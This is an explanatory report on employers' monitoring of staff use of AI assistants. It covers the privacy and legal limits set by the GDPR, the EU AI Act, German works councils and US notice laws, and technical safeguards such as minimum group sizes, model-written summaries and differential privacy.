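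About a week after the criticism spread, Microsoft (2020) announced it was removing the names. The five categories about people would show figures only for the whole organization, and nobody there would be able to use Productivity Score to look up an individual. Microsoft also promised to make clear in the product that the score measured the organization, and said it had never designed the tool to score individual users.

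Microsoft was right that the 800-point score described the organization, but the critics were objecting to the product listing each person's name beside a count of their actions. A manager could use those counts to rank staff without an official personal score.

Even after the change, the three technical categories kept identifiers for each device so that IT staff could fix faults. Because an office laptop usually belongs to one person, these identifiers could still point to individual employees. The promise also covered only Productivity Score. In Microsoft's current Copilot usage report, administrators can reveal employees' names, which the revised Productivity Score did not allow.

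### What employers legitimately need to know

Employers have good reasons to keep some records. Siegel and colleagues list three common ones: maintaining productivity and resources, protecting company interests and secrets, and avoiding legal liability. Other researchers add employees' own safety and development. For the insurer, these reasons include finding out whether someone pasted medical records into an outside chatbot, stopping an agent spending thousands of dollars overnight, and tracing how a letter with the wrong appeal deadline reached a customer.

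These purposes rarely require managers to read everyone's prompts.

| Purpose | Records that would usually be enough | What the purpose does not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing data leaks | Automatic alerts, with a security officer opening the relevant conversation | Letting team leaders browse conversations |
| Controlling costs | Spending by account, with a limit on sudden increases | The text of prompts |
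| Correcting harmful letters | The letter, the draft and the customer's file | Ana's unrelated questions |
| Planning training | Common tasks and errors in a large group | A list of each person's gaps in knowledge |

An investigation sometimes needs more detail. If an agent deletes customer files, the insurer has to know who started the agent and what instructions that person gave it. The insurer can keep detailed logs for this and still deny managers routine access, for example by requiring a security officer and someone from human resources to approve each search. A record of every search would show whether anyone had searched the logs out of curiosity.

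### Data protection law in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any log that the employer can link to a person, even if a code replaces the name. An employer needs a legal basis for such a log. Private employers often rely on their "legitimate interests", which they can do only if collecting and using the data is necessary for a real purpose and the interests of staff do not outweigh that purpose.

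Necessity is a stricter test than usefulness. If the insurer can learn what training to offer from a report on the whole complaints team, it will struggle to justify giving the team leader each person's prompts. The law also restricts using data for a new purpose, so the insurer can't simply use a log kept for investigating leaks in performance reviews. Health information has extra protection, so the insurer would need an additional legal ground to process Ana's message about chemotherapy.

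Consent rarely solves the problem, because it is valid only if people give it freely. European data protection authorities have long warned that employees can seldom refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. If Ana has to tick "I agree" before she can use the assistant she needs for her job, her consent gives the insurer very little legal protection.

An employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. In the assessment, the employer describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures to address them. The authorities' guidance lists systematic monitoring of employees' workstations and internet activity as an example of processing that calls for an assessment. The insurer should therefore carry one out before it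 switches on detailed logging, while it can still choose to collect less.

European human rights law also limits monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer that had banned personal use of its computers recorded an engineer's chat messages, including some to his brother and his fiancée, and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights still found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because Romanian courts had not established whether he knew in advance how closely the employer would monitor him, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A ban on personal use doesn't by itself entitle the insurer to read everything Ana types.

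### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. One high-risk category covers systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior, or to assign tasks based on individual behavior. A model that labels each person's conversations "full delegation" might fall into this category if team leaders use the labels to judge people. An assistant that drafts letters does not fall into it merely because staff use it at work. A simple count of prompts probably isn't an AI system, though the GDPR still covers it.

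These high-risk rules do not yet apply. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement includes AI used in employment, according to the National Law Review. It also delays employers' duty under the Act to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Products already on the market when the rules start do not have to meet them unless their design changes significantly, so some older monitoring software may not have to comply until later.

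In its published examples, the European Commission classifies as high-risk a law firm's system that combines lawyers' billing hours, speed and responsiveness to email into a score for allocating work. A courier company's system that spots misrouted parcels and alerts only the employee in charge is not high-risk, because any monitoring of that employee is incidental. A system that analyzes quiz results from voluntary training and gives feedback only to the employee is also not high-risk.

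According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission presented the draft guidelines that these examples accompanied in May 2026, and the guidelines will not bind courts even in their final form. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace* adds that a system in a high-risk category doesn't qualify for the Act's exemptions if it profiles people, for instance by automatically evaluating their reliability or performance at work. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules by describing its scores of individual workers as a minor administrative aid.

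The EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, with some exceptions, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement for the Act's bans. The emotion recognition ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's voice, face or typing rhythm. The Commission's guidance on banned practices excludes from the ban software that judges mood from the content of written text. Software that guesses from Ana's prompts that she is angry would therefore be allowed under the ban, although the GDPR and the high-risk rules could still restrict it.

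### German works councils

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. The Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices that monitor employees' behavior or performance, so the employer can't introduce them without the council's agreement. The Federal Labor Court applies this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An assistant that keeps individual logs would normally be covered, even if the insurer promised never to read them. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

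Unlike the GDPR, this gives staff a chance to negotiate before the system is introduced. An agreement might limit who sees which reports, set a minimum group size and forbid the use of prompts in disciplinary cases. But a council can't waive the GDPR's protections. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that workplace agreements must also satisfy the regulation's general requirements, including necessity.

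A works council's right to intervene depends on what the employer can see. In January 2024 a labor court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The company had no access to the data in those accounts, so it could not use them to monitor anyone. The council would have had a stronger claim if staff had been using company accounts with a dashboard.

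### US state rules

In the United States, the legality of monitoring usually depends on whether the employer told its staff about it, not on whether it was necessary. Federal law leaves employers wide freedom to monitor their own systems. DMEC's *Weighing In on Electronic Performance Monitoring* reports that Connecticut, Delaware and New York require disclosure.

New York requires employers that monitor staff email, telephone or internet use to give new employees written notice. Employees must acknowledge the notice, and the employer must post it where staff can see it. Penalties start at $500 for a first offense and rise to $3,000 for a third. Connecticut also requires written notice in advance. Delaware employers can either give notice each day an employee uses the company's email or internet, or give it once and have the employee acknowledge it. Once the insurer has given notice, these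 laws do little to limit how many of Ana's prompts it keeps or who reads them.

California's consumer privacy law goes further. Since 2023 it has given employees of larger businesses the right to learn what personal information their employer collects and to request a copy. Regulations the state adopted in 2025 require a risk assessment when a business uses automated processing to infer employees' abilities or performance from systematic observation. If a business uses technology to replace human judgment in decisions such as promotion or dismissal, the regulations also require it, by January 1, 2027, to notify employees in advance and, with exceptions, let them opt out. An insurer with offices in several states may find it simpler to apply the California rules everywhere.

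### Minimum group sizes and the subtraction problem

The simplest technical safeguard is to report only on cohorts above a minimum size. Suppose the insurer sets the minimum at ten. Twelve people work in complaints, and all of them except Ben have permanent contracts. The dashboard allows two reports:

- Whole team: 12 people, with an average of 30 prompts each
- Permanent staff: 11 people, with an average of 29 prompts each

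Both groups are large enough, but anyone with both reports can calculate Ben's figure:

Ben's prompts = (12 × 30) − (11 × 29) = 360 − 319 = 41

The same method works with sensitive topics. If three people in the whole team asked about sick pay and two of them were permanent staff, Ben was the third. The two reports could also come from different months, before and after Ben joined or left, but changes in other people's behavior would then make the result less certain.

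Rounding both averages to whole numbers helps a little, because someone can then conclude only that Ben sent between 30 and 52 prompts. A better defense is to fix the groups in advance and refuse any report that differs from an earlier one by fewer than ten people. The software then has to check each request against all previous reports, including those that other managers have seen.

A minimum group size also fails to protect staff if everyone in the group did the same thing. A report that all 12 people asked about redundancy pay reveals that each of them did, without any subtraction. If one person sends most of the prompts, the team's total is close to that person's own. Raising the minimum reduces this second problem but leaves more teams without results, as Young's minimum of 50 users would.

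### Summaries written by a model

Group counts don't tell an employer what its staff need help with. Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn how people use its Claude models without having analysts read their conversations. As Anthropic described it in 2024, Clio works in stages:

1. A language model extracts general features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out identifying details.
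2. Software groups conversations with similar features.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to omit private information.
4. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations.
5. A model checks the remaining summaries for private information before analysts see them.

In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

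An insurer could use a similar system to learn that many staff ask how to explain flood exclusions, then write better guidance. Analysts would see the label "explaining flood exclusions to customers" rather than Ana's questions. But this protection isn't mathematically guaranteed, because it depends on models following instructions and on other models catching their mistakes. Even without a name, a group called "requests to change shifts around cancer treatment" may identify someone to everyone in a small office.

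Clio draws on far more conversations than the complaints team can supply. If a topic must involve at least ten different people to appear in the summaries, a team of 12 may produce little more than a topic like "writing letters". The threshold has to count people as well as conversations, because 50 conversations about a grievance may all be Ana's. The method protects staff only from people who read the summaries. The original prompts still exist unless the insurer deletes them, and anyone with access to them can read what the summaries leave out.

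### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what a report can reveal about any one person. The software adds random noise to each result, so that the result would be almost as likely if that person were not in the data. A privacy parameter, usually written ε (epsilon), sets the strength of the protection. For any possible result:

probability with Ana's data ≤ e^ε × probability without Ana's data

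A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. With ε = 0.5, Ana's presence in the data can raise or lower the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Suppose her manager thinks there is a 50% chance that she uses the assistant. A single count of users can raise that estimate to at most 62%, even if the manager already knows whether everyone else uses it.

A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its size depends on how much one person could change the result:

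standard deviation of the noise = √2 × largest change one person can make ÷ ε

One person can change a count of users by at most 1, so with ε = 0.5 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 ÷ 0.5, or about 2.8 people. In a team of 10, that is 28 percentage points. If seven people used the assistant, the report could easily show four or ten. In a unit of 1,000, the same noise is about 0.3 percentage points, which hardly matters.

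Prompt totals need more noise, because one person can send hundreds of prompts. If the insurer counts at most 100 prompts per person, the noise has a standard deviation of about 283 prompts. A team of 10 averaging 40 prompts each sends only 400, so its total would be too noisy to use. For 1,000 people with the same average, the standard deviation would be about 0.7% of the total.

Noise also makes it hard to tell whether Ben was counted by subtracting one count from another, because the difference between two noisy counts has a standard deviation of 4 people. But each new report reveals a little more. If the insurer publishes a count with fresh noise every week for a year and the true number stays the same, anyone can average the 52 reports. Averaging cuts the typical error from 2.8 people to 0.4, which makes the true count fairly clear.

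The insurer therefore needs a privacy budget, a limit on the total ε across all its reports. Dividing a total of 0.5 equally among 52 weekly counts would raise the standard deviation of each to about 147 people, or 15 percentage points even in a unit of 1,000, so a quarterly report would be better. Like Clio's summaries, differential privacy protects what leaves the database but does not stop an administrator from opening the database itself.

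Deleting data protects staff. The insurer could keep the text of prompts for a few weeks for security investigations, then keep only counts. Retention rules can conflict with deletion. For example, once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, employers will have to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. This requirement wouldn't necessarily cover the assistant's chats, but it could cover the records of a classifier that evaluates staff.

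### What cohort reports can't measure

Stronger privacy protections make some questions about reliance impossible to answer. To calculate appropriate reliance, the insurer has to link all four entries for the same letter, from the first answer to the correct one. How much it can learn about Team A in the earlier example depends on which records it keeps.

| What the insurer keeps | What it can learn about Team A | What remains hidden |
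|---|---|---|
| Team totals only | The team gained 20 correct answers overall | Whether advice corrected 28 answers and spoiled 8, or corrected 20 and spoiled none |
| The four entries for each letter, without names | Advice corrected 28 answers and spoiled 8 | Whether the 8 belong to one person or to eight |
| The same entries, with a code for each person | Whether mistakes are concentrated, and whether the same people improve | Who they are, for anyone without the key to the codes |
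| The same entries, with names | Whom to offer help | Nothing about identity |

The second row is enough for many decisions because it gives the team's relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance without scoring individuals. The insurer has to remove more than names, because its case system shows who handled each complaint. After experts add the correct answers, it could delete the case numbers and exact times.

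Without personal codes, though, the insurer can't separate beginners from experts unless it records experience as a broad category. If results improve, it also can't tell whether people learned from their mistakes or better-performing staff joined the team. Its confidence intervals may be too narrow, since 20 decisions by one person are weaker evidence about a team than 20 decisions by 20 people.

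Scoring Ana individually would intrude the most on her privacy, and the score would still be imprecise. Suppose she writes 40 letters a week for eight weeks and, as in Team A, she is right at first and the AI is wrong in one letter out of ten. That gives 32 such cases. If she keeps her own answer in 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 77%, so she could be well below or well above the team's average. Even this estimate would take about 64 hours of expert review, at half an hour for each of the 128 letters where she and the AI initially disagree. For most employers, such an imprecise score would not justify recording every judgment she makes for two months.

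### Feedback, short studies and outside custodians

One way to measure in more detail without giving managers the details is to provide feedback that only the employee can see. The assistant could tell Ana, "You changed four correct deadlines to wrong ones this month," without telling her boss. She could then check deadlines more carefully without worrying about how she looks. This would also avoid the pressure that made the workers in Almog's study follow good advice less often when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

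Private feedback could still be unwelcome. Siegel and colleagues found higher stress with feedback, which is a reason for caution even though their comparison can't separate private feedback from reports that managers also see. The mechanics Bernstein and Li studied felt pressure to conform when they could see their own figures, but they could also see their teammates'. Staff should be able to turn the feedback off, and the insurer needs a rule that managers may not ask to see it. Without that rule, a manager could ask to see an employee's screen, and the feedback would no longer be private.

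Legally, this design resembles the Commission's example of training feedback that goes only to the employee, though that example concerns quizzes in voluntary courses rather than real letters to customers. The insurer would still need to protect the data under the GDPR, preferably by calculating the results on Ana's computer and storing no central copy.

A short study suits questions about the assistant rather than about individuals. For example, the insurer could ask for volunteers for six weeks, collect first answers and linked decisions, publish results for the whole group, and delete the personal records on a date it announces beforehand. Team leaders shouldn't know who volunteered, because they could hold a refusal against someone. In Europe, the insurer should normally rely on a legal basis other than consent, given the doubts about employees' consent, and treat the volunteers' agreement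 as an extra protection. People who are uneasy about their use of AI may decline, so the results may not represent the whole staff.

An outside custodian, such as a university or a specialist firm, can hold the records that connect people to their decisions. The insurer sends case data under a code, the custodian links it to survey answers and expert reviews, and the insurer receives only group results. The custodian can then follow the same people for a year without showing managers anyone's history, so those who decide on promotions can't see who made which mistake.

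The contract matters more than the custodian's reputation. It should forbid the insurer from requesting individual results, limit overlapping reports, set a deletion date and give staff representatives the right to inspect what the custodian has released. The insurer remains responsible under the GDPR for the processing it arranges, and a court may still order access. The arrangement also creates another copy of sensitive data that someone could steal. If the insurer keeps the full, named prompt log on its own servers, the custodian gives staff very little protection.
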